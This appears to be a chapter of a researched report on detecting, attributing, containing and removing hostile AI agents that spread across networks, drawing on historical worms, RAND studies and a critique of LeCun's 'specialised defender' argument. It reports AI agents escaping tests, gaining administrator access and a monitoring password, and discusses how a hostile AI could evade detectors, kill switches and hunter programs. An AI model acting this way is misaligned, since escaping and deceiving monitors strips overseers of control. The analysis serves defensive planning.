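Even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if hostile AIs are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000,000 agents are hostile, and a detector catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. On average, it will flag about 10 hostile agents and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alarms will be correct.

The detector is still useful. Before the check, the odds that any given agent was hostile were about 1 to 100,000. An alarm multiplies those odds by 990, the detection rate of 0.99 divided by the false-alarm rate of 0.001, and brings them to about 1 to 100. This narrows a million suspects to about a thousand, but an alarm alone would be a terrible basis for shutting down machines automatically.

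A second check can change the picture completely, provided that its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If it is equally accurate, a second alarm multiplies the odds by 990 again, to almost 10 to 1. If the same harmless agents tend to fool both checks, much of the benefit disappears:

| Checks an agent must fail | Hostile agents flagged | Harmless agents flagged | Alarms that are right |
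| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One check | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Two independent checks | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
| Two checks, where half of the first one's false alarms also fool the second | 9.8 | 500 | 2% |

Independent evidence is hard to get. Two language models reading the same records will probably make some of the same mistakes. For example, both might flag a security company's agent that has permission to test a client's defences. A missing agent ID and contact with a honeypot are closer to independent, because they are different kinds of evidence. Honeypots are especially helpful because they have no legitimate users, so almost any contact with one is suspicious.

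Requiring two alarms also lets more hostile agents through. The chance that at least one of the 10 hostile agents escapes detection rises from about 10% with one check to about 18% with two. That may be acceptable for ordinary crime, but it is more worrying if a single missed agent could copy itself or do enormous damage. A sensible defender might investigate after one alarm but require more evidence before doing anything disruptive.

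Security teams already have this problem. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite one study in which security centres received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67% of them unreviewed, and another which found that up to 99% of alerts were false in some workplaces. The example also understates the difficulty, because it assumes defenders can examine all million agents. If half of the hostile agents run on private machines that no detector can monitor, improving detectors elsewhere won't find them.

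### Finding out who is responsible

A defender can detect that an AI is attacking a network without knowing who sent it, or whether anyone did. A state, a criminal or a terrorist might be directing it, or it might have escaped from a developer who wants it back. Identifying the model may not help much. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, Claude agents installed copies of Qwen, so an investigator who found Qwen on a compromised machine would have learned almost nothing about who was behind the break-in.

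According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, how to tell whether a highly autonomous agent is under human control is an unsolved problem. Public accusations can also be hard for others to check. The researchers point out that Anthropic did not publish the evidence behind its claim that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the 2025 campaign. Anthropic may have good reasons for secrecy, but a government deciding whether to retaliate would want to see the evidence.

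RAND, an American policy research organisation, explored how much attribution would matter in a crisis through an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise. The players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each run lasted two hours and had two turns.

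In the first turn, a huge cyberattack struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun taking over factories. Nobody knew the agents' motives.

The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. Smith and colleagues note that it would be hard to mobilise against China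 while seeking its close help.

A wrong accusation could therefore drive away a country whose help was essential. A malicious builder might want that, and Pistono and Yampolskiy had already imagined a hostile AI turning governments against one another. Time pressure could make such an accusation more likely. Players who were unsure whether more attacks were coming tended to favour more aggressive action.

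They did identify some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted a way to find out quickly who owned an AI agent and whether its attack was deliberate. Much of the necessary expertise is in private companies, and the government would need information from the owners of the affected networks.

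The exercise shows how informed people reasoned about an invented crisis, but not how well their responses would have worked. The designers also told the players in the second turn who or what was responsible, whereas a real government might have to act without ever being sure. There can also be more than one culprit. If terrorists released an AI and then lost control of it, governments would have to pursue the terrorists and contain the AI at the same time.

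### Whether detection has kept up with capability

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, published *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* in December 2026. Verma (2026) writes that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after agents escaped from tests that summer. But she argues that "we can't contain or control what we can't see", and that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

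The summer's incidents give her argument some support. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, an opinion piece, says that agents in an earlier training run gained administrator access within six weeks, and that staff noticed them only when they crashed a server. It adds that agents later obtained the password for a security monitoring tool, and that OpenAI took about two months to understand everything that had happened.

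Detection worked quickly in the UK test in which the agent invented identities. The AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review. The institute was running the test on machines it controlled. But OpenAI also owned the systems where its agents were active, so ownership doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice in time.

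Researchers have begun to identify warning signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026, adapts a method intelligence agencies use to track emerging threats and sorts warning signs by severity, from scattered incidents to a failure that corrective measures no longer fix. In *Something Mysterious Is Happening*, the institute says some of its seven indicators have already appeared in experiments or real use. But companies' safety frameworks still set no clear threshold for an emergency response, according to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*.

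Even a good warning system of this kind could miss a malicious builder. The institute defines loss of control as an AI system departing from its authorised limits until its operator can no longer stop it. A malicious builder's AI may do exactly what its operator has authorised, and the operator may be able to stop it at any time. Defenders would have to recognise the harm it does to others, and by then it may already have copied itself to machines they haven't found.

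## Containing and removing a hostile AI that has spread

Defenders who discover that a hostile AI has copied itself to other people's machines have four jobs:

- Slowing it means reducing the rate at which new copies appear, for example by repairing the flaws it uses to break in.
- Isolating it means cutting off the machines it occupies, so that the copies there can't spread, receive orders or harm anything else.
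- Removing it means destroying every working copy.
- Recovering means getting the affected machines and services running again, with good reason to trust them.

Slowing the spread, isolating copies, removing them and repairing the damage are separate jobs, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next. An outbreak that slows from doubling every day to doubling every week is still growing. Isolating the known copies doesn't stop the unknown ones, and an isolated copy may start again when somebody reconnects its machine. Removing the last copy doesn't repair the damage, and any passwords the AI stole will work until someone changes them.

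Containment and removal are easiest when a company is dealing with one of its own agents. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* describes a product from JetStream Security that records which agents a company has and what each is supposed to do. If an agent that schedules flights tries to order computers, the product can isolate and restart that agent without shutting down the rest. Even then, the company also has to find out what the agent affected. When a monitoring company surveyed IT leaders, 90% were confident of finding rogue agents, but only 26% expected to know within minutes how much the agents had affected.

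Defenders have no list of the machines that a hostile AI has secretly entered. One proposal is to send another program to find and remove it, which people have tried against simpler programs since the early 1970s.

### Reaper and Creeper

In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the American company BBN, wrote a demonstration program called Creeper that moved between computers on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how Creeper would start to print a file, stop, find another computer with the same operating system, move there and start running again. Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson made a version that sometimes copied itself as well as moving. He then wrote Reaper, which travelled through the network looking for copies of Creeper and logging them out.

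Tomlinson said in OSNews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014) that the possibility of a bug leaving Creeper copying itself forever led to Reaper. At most 28 computers could run Creeper, so Reaper could keep a list of those it had visited and check them all, unless part of the network became disconnected. He remembered no unintended problems from Creeper, and neither account mentions any damage from Reaper.

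Conditions strongly favored Reaper. The computers' operators had given permission and installed software that let programs move between machines, so Reaper didn't have to break in. Creeper didn't hide or resist removal. When the interviewer asked whether a modern Reaper could clear today's viruses from networks, Tomlinson said he had thought about it for about 45 seconds and did not think it was practical.

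At Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Shoch and Hupp wrote worms that put idle computers to work. They left a small worm running one night and returned to find dozens of machines apparently crashed. When they restarted a machine, the worm took it over and crashed it again. They suspected that one copy had become corrupted, but they couldn't tell which machines were still spreading it, and some machines were in locked rooms.

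The researchers had built in an emergency stop. They sent a special message through the network that shut down every copy of the worm. This removed the worm but left 100 dead machines around the building, which the researchers still had to recover.

The emergency stop worked because the worm's makers had built it in. A malicious builder would probably leave it out or keep the signal secret. AI companies are now building their own emergency stops, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

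### Welchia and Blaster

The Blaster worm began spreading on 11 August 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a patch almost four weeks earlier, but many people hadn't installed it. A week after Blaster appeared, someone released a second worm, Welchia, which used the same flaw to remove the first. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reports that Welchia took control of a computer, deleted Blaster if it was there, installed Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. It then searched the network for more computers to enter.

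On individual machines, Welchia often did what its author seems to have wanted. It deleted Blaster, but according to Microsoft it didn't always install the patch. Its effect on the whole outbreak is harder to judge. Internet News' *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions* reported that Blaster infections had fallen by 15 to 20 percent in 48 hours, but owners and network managers were also patching machines and blocking Blaster at the time. Two years later, Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies of Blaster a day, according to eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*.

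The damage came mainly from Welchia's searches, which flooded networks with traffic. CBS News reported that Air Canada had to check in passengers by hand, and that the worm interfered with Kentucky state computers handling Medicaid and food stamps. A director at the security company Symantec said Welchia also made it harder for many network administrators to clean up after Blaster.

Some of Welchia's victims had little or no trouble with Blaster. The US Navy had escaped Blaster and tested Microsoft's patch, and was about to roll it out when Welchia arrived. Welchia nearly halted web services on 50,000 Navy computers, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). In Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003), a Navy official said Welchia had acted as "an unintentional denial-of-service attack". The Department of Veterans Affairs had also coped with Blaster, but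 its network couldn't handle Welchia.

Defenders can isolate a program before they have removed it. Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003) reports that the Navy announced it had contained the worm the day after it struck, but had only begun to clean the infected systems.

Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher at Berkeley, called the Navy's experience the "final nail in the coffin" for using worms as defenders in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (2003). That goes a little too far if applied to every possible hunter, because a better design could have searched more slowly. But a hunter that doesn't know where its target is has to search places where the target isn't, which burdens people who never had the original problem.

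Welchia did have one useful safety feature, an expiry date. It would remove itself if it was still running on 1 January 2004. Van Dussen (2004), in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, estimated that people had cleaned only 20 to 30 percent of infected machines by then. Most of the remaining copies seem to have deleted themselves when their machines restarted in January, and network traffic returned to normal. This is one network operator's estimate, but it suggests that the expiry date removed more copies than people did. However, the worm stayed active for more than four months before it expired, and during that time other people released modified versions that Welchia's creator could not control.

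### Hajime and Mirai

In 2016 a program called Mirai took over large numbers of internet-connected devices, such as cameras and home routers. Its operators controlled the devices remotely as a network, called a botnet, and used them to overwhelm websites with traffic. A second botnet, Hajime, soon competed for the same kinds of device.

Radware's *The Rise of the Botnets* describes how Hajime removed other botnets' software and closed some of the openings through which it had entered. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hajime Malware Infects Tens of Thousands of IoT Devices*, it blocked four network ports (the numbered channels through which a device accepts connections), including some that Mirai was known to use. Every ten minutes it displayed a message from its author, who claimed to be "just a white hat", or well-intentioned hacker, securing some systems.

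Hajime protected many devices from Mirai by blocking ports, but this didn't repair the weaknesses behind them, so the protection lasted only as long as the blocks did. Hajime also stayed on the devices afterward, and its author could send it new instructions.

None of these accounts reports Hajime attacking anyone. Hajime had replaced a known danger to the devices' owners, but they had no way of knowing whether it would start attacking others. Imperva, a security company, told eSecurity Planet that someone could use so many captured devices for many purposes, including the kind of attack Mirai carried out.

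Hajime would also have been hard to shut down, because it had no central server for defenders to seize. *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, by Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, explains that it received its orders through a public peer-to-peer system, in which machines pass data directly to one another. Hajime's author also kept adding new ways to break in. These features would be as useful to a capable AI as to a program hunting it.

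### The race between spread and removal

If a hostile AI doubles its number of copies every 12 hours, one copy becomes four after a day and 64 after three days. If defenders sweep once at the end of each day, there will be four copies for every one that was left after the previous sweep. They have to remove more than 75% of the copies in each sweep for the total to fall.

More generally, if the number of copies doubles every *T* hours, it multiplies by 2^(24/*T*) each day. Defenders must remove a share greater than 1 − 2^(−24/*T*) to shrink it. A shorter doubling time raises the share they must remove, and also the number of copies that exist by the time they start:

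| Doubling time | Share defenders must remove each day | Copies after 1 day | Copies after 3 days | Copies after 7 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 hours | More than 94% | 16 | 4,096 | 268 million |
| 12 hours | More than 75% | 4 | 64 | 16,384 |
| 24 hours | More than 50% | 2 | 8 | 128 |
| 48 hours | More than 29% | 1.4 | 2.8 | 11 |

Removing copies only slightly faster than the AI makes them isn't much use. If the AI starts with 64 copies and doubles every 12 hours, defenders who remove 80% of copies a day need 19 days to bring the expected number below one. If they remove 90% a day, they need five days. If they remove 70%, the number keeps growing.

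Late detection does more harm than those percentages suggest, because defenders usually have limited people and tools. Suppose they can clean 1,000 machines a day. If they start after four days, when there are 256 copies, the number quadruples to 1,024 by the end of the next day. They remove 1,000 that day and the rest a day later. If they start after five days, the 1,024 existing copies become 4,096 by the end of the next day. Removing 1,000 leaves 3,096, and the defenders can't catch up unless they increase their capacity.

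Defenders can address this problem in two ways. They can slow the spread. If patching lengthens the doubling time from 12 hours to 24, the share they must remove each day falls from 75% to 50%. They can also make their capacity grow with the outbreak by using a hunter that copies itself, since each machine it cleans can become a base for cleaning others. Welchia's author presumably had a similar idea.

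The model leaves out a lot, and it is too pessimistic in one respect, because no outbreak can double forever. In its first hours Blaster doubled about every nine minutes, much faster than people could respond, but within eight hours its activity had begun to fall. Vulnerable machines were limited in number, and network managers were blocking the worm. A hostile AI that needs powerful graphics processors would have fewer suitable machines than Blaster did, and the AI worm that Guan and colleagues built spread far more slowly.

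The model underestimates how long it takes to remove the last copies. In the model, every copy is equally easy to find, but in practice defenders remove the easy ones first. After its peak, Blaster's activity fell by half about every 12 hours. At that pace it would have almost vanished in little more than a week, but after about four days the decline levelled off. A monitor covering a block of unused internet addresses recorded about 106,000 infected addresses in a day during the outbreak, and still recorded as many as 4,100 a day a year later. Many of the machines still infected probably belonged to people who didn't know or didn't care.

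An ordinary worm that survives on a few thousand neglected machines is a nuisance, but one hidden copy of a hostile AI that can find new ways in could restart the whole outbreak. The model also assumes a fixed doubling time, although such an AI might copy itself faster when it noticed the defenders, or stop copying and hide. Finally, the model assumes that a cleaned machine stays clean, but if defenders remove a copy without repairing the weakness it used, another copy can reinfect the machine the same day.

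### An electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown

If removal falls far enough behind, governments might consider drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI. Vermeer told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that people often suggested such "wild options" without asking whether they would work.

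Vermeer considered only an extreme emergency, in which the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and the US government has concluded that it is an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the government itself. He chose options that could have worldwide reach and that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone. He therefore left out smaller measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. He defined a rogue AI as one outside human control, which excludes an AI that still obeys a malicious builder, but the methods of destroying copies of either would be much the same.

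The first option is to try to destroy the computers the AI runs on by exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. At its strongest, the pulse could put about 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small electronic parts.

Buildings would protect many of those computers. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field's strength to about a tenth, and Vermeer thinks large data centres may be especially well shielded. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between explosions for the atmosphere to recover.

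Vermeer argues that four things would have to be true for the plan to make sense:

- The pulse would have to damage enough of the right equipment, which nobody can know without trying it.
- The United States would need enough suitable weapons and missiles.
- The attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to survive and fight back.
- Other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating, although the attack would look exactly like a nuclear first strike.

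He doubts that anyone could meet all four. If defenders know where the AI is running, they can cut the power there. If they don't, they would be destroying other people's electricity and communications in the hope of hitting it.

The second option is to shut down the internet to stop copies of the AI from spreading or coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it. The first targets the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to announce the addresses they can reach. If all the largest network companies withdrew their announcements together, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of those companies are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change. A capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks.

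The second way is to shut down the Domain Name System, which translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. This concentration makes it easier to shut down than the routing system, but other servers keep copies of its records, so many lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI that had stored the numerical addresses might not need the names.

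The third way is to disconnect the physical equipment. More than 1,000 exchange points join networks, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still carry some traffic. Vermeer considers it impossible to complete a physical shutdown quickly enough to be useful.

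Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. Its copies would keep running on the machines they had captured. People would have to find and remove them without the internet, while coping with the loss of payment systems, traffic control and other essential services. A shutdown might still be worthwhile if it gave defenders time and they had a way to use it. Without a way to remove the copies, the outbreak could resume as soon as the internet came back.

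### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

Vermeer's third option is the closest to an AI police force. He proposes two kinds of AI tool, one to deprive the hostile AI of computing power and one to remove it. He describes both as narrow systems with little or no autonomy, although they would have to spread through other people's computers and adapt to resistance.

The first tool, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up their computing power on pointless calculations. RAND's Edward Geist came up with the original idea, in which digital organisms escape from a simulation into real computers. Vermeer adapted it into a weapon that would work like a pest introduced into an ecosystem to compete with an invasive species.

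Digital vermin would need to break into machines and stay there. They would also have to modify themselves well enough to run on different kinds of machine and compete with the hostile AI. Ideally, they would have a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards. Vermeer treats the switch as optional, partly because stopping the AI might matter more than cleaning up, and partly because the AI might discover the switch and use it.

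Digital vermin wouldn't have to recognise or understand the hostile AI to take computing power from it, which is an advantage if the AI keeps changing its appearance. But they would take computing power from everybody else too. They would deliberately cause disruption similar to what Welchia caused by accident when it disabled networks. A hospital's computers, for example, could become too busy for either the hostile AI or the hospital to use.

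The second tool, a "hunter/killer AI", would search for copies of the hostile AI and remove them. It has three requirements:

- It must be able to break into machines and stay on them.
- It must be capable enough to disrupt, contain or remove an adaptable opponent that has a lot of computing power.
- It must remain under human control, or reliably share human goals.

Vermeer thinks the first requirement is reasonable, since an AI able to spread so widely would show that such hacking skills exist. This assumes that the hostile AI hasn't secured its machines against newcomers. Hajime secured its machines to some extent by blocking four ports, and a more capable AI could do so much more thoroughly.

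The other two requirements may conflict. The hostile AI can try any method, change its own code and act without waiting for approval. If the hunter has to ask a person before entering each machine, it may arrive after its target has left, and if it can't change its own methods, it may fail once the target has learned them. More independence would help the hunter win, but could also make it harder to stop, or leave people with a second uncontrolled AI. Vermeer considers adding other AI systems to keep the hunter within limits, but those limits might also make it too weak to compete.

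Vermeer presents this as a possibility and doesn't prove that the two requirements are incompatible. How serious the conflict is probably depends on which kind of independence the hunter needs. A hunter might be free to invent new ways of finding its target but not to choose a different target. It might also have an expiry date, as Welchia did, which needn't slow it down while it works. But Welchia's opponent didn't try to interfere with the date, whereas a capable hostile AI might change a machine's clock to make the hunter delete itself, or alter a captured copy so that it never expired.

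The defender may have an important advantage in computing power. The hostile AI would have to break into scattered devices and hold them against their owners, while a government could give whole data centres to the AI hunting it. Vermeer suggests that if capability depends mainly on computing power, this advantage could make up for the restrictions that keep the defensive AI under control. For example, people could let it run many more searches and test many more plans while still requiring approval for the most dangerous actions.

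This advantage depends on who released the hostile AI. A criminal's AI might have to scavenge for computing power, but a government or a large company could give its AI data centres too. The hunter also has to act on the infected machines, which may be too small to run a powerful model. It could run in a data centre and send them instructions over the internet, but only while the internet worked.

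That complicates Vermeer's suggestion to use the three options in layers. In his example, the AI tools attack first, an internet shutdown then limits further spread, and the electromagnetic pulse remains a last resort. The shutdown could cut the hunter off from its data centres and human supervisors while both AIs were still running on captured machines. Anyone planning to use both measures would have to decide beforehand whether to give the hunter enough independence to finish the job alone or a rule that it must stop if isolated.

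Vermeer concludes that AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options but remain highly speculative. Nobody has publicly shown a hunter/killer AI removing a capable hostile AI from machines around the world.

He therefore concludes that governments should plan with other countries before a crisis, because a group of prepared countries could take many local actions, such as cutting power to particular data centres, that the United States couldn't carry out alone. He also concludes that governments should put most of their effort into preventing such an AI from spreading.

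## The argument that a specialised defender always wins

LeCun was far more confident than Vermeer that a hunting AI would work. He reasoned from machines such as chess programs, which beat almost everyone at one task and can do nothing else. He argued that a machine built only to destroy a hostile AI would be better at that task than its target would be at surviving.

LeCun made the argument in a Facebook post in early 2016, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. He put the post between tags that read "not being really serious". He wrote that engineers were already good at building machines with superhuman intelligence in very narrow domains, such as a $30 toy that wins at chess or a system that picks out one face among millions. They did not know how to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do many kinds of intellectual work. He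 argued that taking over the world would require an AGI that someone had "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable".

LeCun argued that if somebody built an AGI that tried to take over the world, people would only need to build a narrow AI to destroy it. Given the same computing resources, he reasoned, the narrow AI would win because it would use all of them for the fight, while the AGI would use some of its own for the takeover.

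In the 2019 debate with Russell and Bengio he repeated, this time without the joke tags, that such a machine "will win every time" if it has similar computing resources. He argued that specialised machines always beat general ones, and no longer mentioned the AGI's divided effort.

Taken together, the two versions need four premises:

1. The defender has about as much computing power as the hostile AI.
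2. Specialised machines beat general ones.
3. The hostile AI has to divide its effort between its goal and its own defence.
4. The defender exists in time and can reach its target.

LeCun stated the first three and took the last for granted.

### Do specialists still beat generalists?

In 2016 the record favoured specialists. The superhuman machines on LeCun's list each did one thing, and no general machine could compete with them.

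The record since then doesn't support the claim that a specialised defender always wins. LeCun now grants that general language models are good at some specialised work. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, he called these models "not very smart" but made exceptions for coding and mathematics. In the same speech, he said they can invent new things in those fields, partly because a computer can check whether a program or a theorem is correct (transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He made a similar concession in Seoul that October, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026).

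His exceptions matter here because hacking is close to coding. Much of it is reading and writing programs, and an attacker often learns within seconds whether a break-in has worked. Xataka's *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA* reports that companies including Mozilla tested Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that Anthropic gave to a few users in April 2026, and found it astonishingly good at cybersecurity. Guan and colleagues' worm also ran on a general model, with no extra training.

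Specialisation still helps, but mostly in the software around the model. BlueSTAR, for example, combined a language model with fixed rules. Attackers can also build such software around a general model, as Guan and colleagues did. A contest between two such systems would be very different from a chess program playing a person.

LeCun also assumed that the attacker would be a generalist. Erfan Noury, a reader who commented on Muehlhauser's reply, pointed out that a narrow AI could threaten people too, and might be easier to build. A malicious builder could release a program that only breaks into machines and copies itself, in which case LeCun's defender would face another specialist.

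### Is destroying a hostile AI a narrow task?

Chess suits a specialised machine unusually well. Both players see the whole board and follow the same rules, and checkmate is unambiguous. Neither player can tamper with the other's thinking or keep playing from a backup after checkmate.

A defender sent after a hostile AI would have none of these advantages. It would need to hack into computers, since the hostile AI may be running on machines whose owners don't know it is there or don't want it removed. It would also need to cope with deception, such as decoy copies, altered records, or a forged order to stand down.

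A specialised defender would also have to make judgements about people. Suppose an agent is probing a hospital's network for weaknesses. It may belong to a criminal or to a security company the hospital has hired to test its defences, and it may run the same commands in either case. To tell the difference, the defender has to work out who sent the agent and whether the hospital agreed. If the agent is hostile, the defender still has to decide whether removing it is worth interrupting the hospital's work. People could make that decision instead, but waiting for them would delay the response, which is part of the control dilemma Vermeer described.

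LeCun's word "narrow" can refer to a narrow purpose or a narrow range of abilities. A chess program is narrow in both senses. A hunter could have a single purpose, but it would need abilities about as broad as those of the AI it was hunting. Its single purpose would let it concentrate its effort, as LeCun said, but wouldn't make it more skilful than its opponent. It also wouldn't be as harmless as a chess program, because if it malfunctioned, it would do so inside other people's computers.

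Some defensive tasks are narrow, such as recognising a known malicious file or repairing a known flaw. LeCun's premise is most believable for tools that perform them. These tools can slow a hostile AI or keep it out of particular machines, which is much less than destroying it.

### A simple contest model

Economists often study conflicts with a model in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. This model can be used to estimate how much the hostile AI's divided effort would help the defender. If the defender puts effort *D* into destroying the hostile AI, and the hostile AI puts effort *A* into defending itself, the defender wins with probability *D*/(*D* + *A*).

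In a simple example, each side has 100 units of resources. The defender spends all of its units on the fight, while the hostile AI spends 50 on self-defence and 50 on seizing control. The defender's chance of winning is then 100/150, or two in three, compared with one in two if both sides put equal effort into the fight. LeCun was therefore right that divided effort is a handicap, but the defender would still lose one time in three.

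If the hostile AI has 300 units and again spends half on self-defence, the defender's chance falls to 100/250, or 40%. The two sides have equal chances when the hostile AI has twice the defender's resources, because half its resources then match all of the defender's.

The same calculation can include specialisation. If a specialised design doubles the value of each unit of the defender's resources, its chance of winning rises from 67% to 80% when resources are equal, and from 40% to 57% when the hostile AI has three times as much. Specialisation would matter a lot if it did give the defender an advantage of that size.

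The result also depends on how decisive a small advantage is. In some contests luck plays a large part, and in others the slightly stronger side nearly always wins. Raising both efforts to a power *m* captures this difference, so that the defender's chance becomes *D*^*m*/(*D*^*m* + *A*^*m*). The larger *m* is, the more decisive a small advantage becomes. In this table the hostile AI always spends half of its resources on self-defence, and the specialist has no extra skill:

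| Value of *m* | Defender's chance, equal resources | Defender's chance, hostile AI has three times the resources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 59% | 45% |
| 1 | 67% | 40% |
| 2 | 80% | 31% |
| 5 | 97% | 12% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 2% |

LeCun's claim that the specialised defender wins "every time" is nearly correct if both sides have equal resources and *m* is large. But if the hostile AI can put more resources into the fight itself than the defender can, a large *m* makes his conclusion badly wrong, because decisive contests favour whoever is ahead. The assumption of equal resources therefore matters more when *m* is large.

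It isn't clear which row is closest to a real conflict between AI systems. A weak attacker can sometimes get in through one forgotten password, which suggests a low *m*. But a system that copies itself slightly faster than its opponent can remove the copies will soon be far ahead, which suggests a high *m*.

The hostile AI's fifty-fifty split is also an assumption. A malicious builder could tell the AI to put everything into surviving at first and to seize control later. With equal resources, the defender's chance is then 50% for every value of *m*. Postponing the takeover gives people time to find the copies and cut off their power. But even without a delay, some resources serve both purposes. When a hostile AI captures another machine, it gains computing power for its goal and a place for a spare copy. A builder who wants to destroy rather than govern may also need to set aside less for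 the goal.

The defender may not be able to put all its power into the fight. It has to search for its target, avoid damaging bystanders' machines and remain under human control. If those duties take half its effort, and the hostile AI also spends half on self-defence, the two are evenly matched again.

LeCun's "every time" is even harder to defend if there are many attacks. A defender that wins two times in three has a 13% chance of winning five independent contests in a row. Even one that wins 97% of the time has only about a 54% chance of winning 20. A defender's loss need not be final, because people could regroup and try something else, and an AI that has beaten one defender is still far from controlling a country. But a malicious builder can also learn from a defeat and release another version.

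The remaining assumption is equal resources, which LeCun stated as a condition but did not defend. A prankster with one rented graphics processor would have far less computing power than the defenders, while a government that deliberately released a hostile AI might have as much as anyone trying to stop it. The outcome of the contest model depends heavily on whether well-meaning people can count on having more resources, which is a separate argument.

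### Arriving in time and reaching the target

In the 2016 post, the narrow AI that destroys the malevolent AGI is built after the AGI appears. The hostile AI could use that delay to capture machines. Suppose each side would have had 100 units of resources without the delay, but the hostile AI doubles its resources twice before the defender is ready. If it still spends half on self-defence, the defender's chance of winning (with *m* = 1) falls from 67% to 33%. After four doublings it is 11%. Powerful machines are scarce, so an AI that has to steal its hardware may not manage four doublings, but LeCun's argument does not rule them out.

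People could build the defender beforehand, but they would have to prepare it for an opponent nobody has seen. A malicious builder who obtained a copy of the defender, however, could try attacks on it until one worked.

In a 2019 exchange with Bengio on a related problem, LeCun said that if people can build AI clever enough to stop them from setting its goals, they can also build equally powerful AI to set those goals. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fakes and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real examples. Bengio answered that discriminators tend to be biased, and that training against a discriminator that never changes doesn't work because the first network settles on a single kind of output.

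They were discussing how to give an AI good goals, not how to build a specialised defender, but the difficulty seems likely to carry over. If the defender stays the same, an attacker needs to find only one kind of behaviour that it misjudges. The defender would therefore have to keep learning, and its owners would have to keep checking what it had learned.

The defender must also find and reach the hostile AI. If it can do so only half the time, a two-in-three chance of winning the fight becomes a one-in-three chance overall. It has no chance against a copy on a disconnected computer in the builder's house until human police seize the computer.

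### What Zador, Russell and Muehlhauser answered

Zador's protector robots were part of a different argument, about deterrence. Replying to Russell's example of the coffee robot, he said that switching off the human is a bad plan unless the robot is omnipotent, because people might retaliate or build protector robots. The protectors wouldn't need to win every time, because they would only have to make violence riskier than simply fetching the coffee.

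That claim is more modest than LeCun's, and it is a better argument about accidents. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has good reason to avoid a fight it may lose. But a malicious builder can choose a goal that makes the fight worth the risk, or may not mind if the AI is destroyed after it has done enough damage. Deterrence might still work on some builders, such as criminals, but will do little to discourage an ideologue who is prepared to die.

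Russell called Zador's solution "frankly terrifying" and supposed that the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, would approve. Its supporters often argue that the answer to armed criminals is more armed citizens. Russell didn't explain the comparison, but Bengio took him to mean that the defensive robots could leave people worse off, because they would carry weapons and might themselves have the wrong goals.

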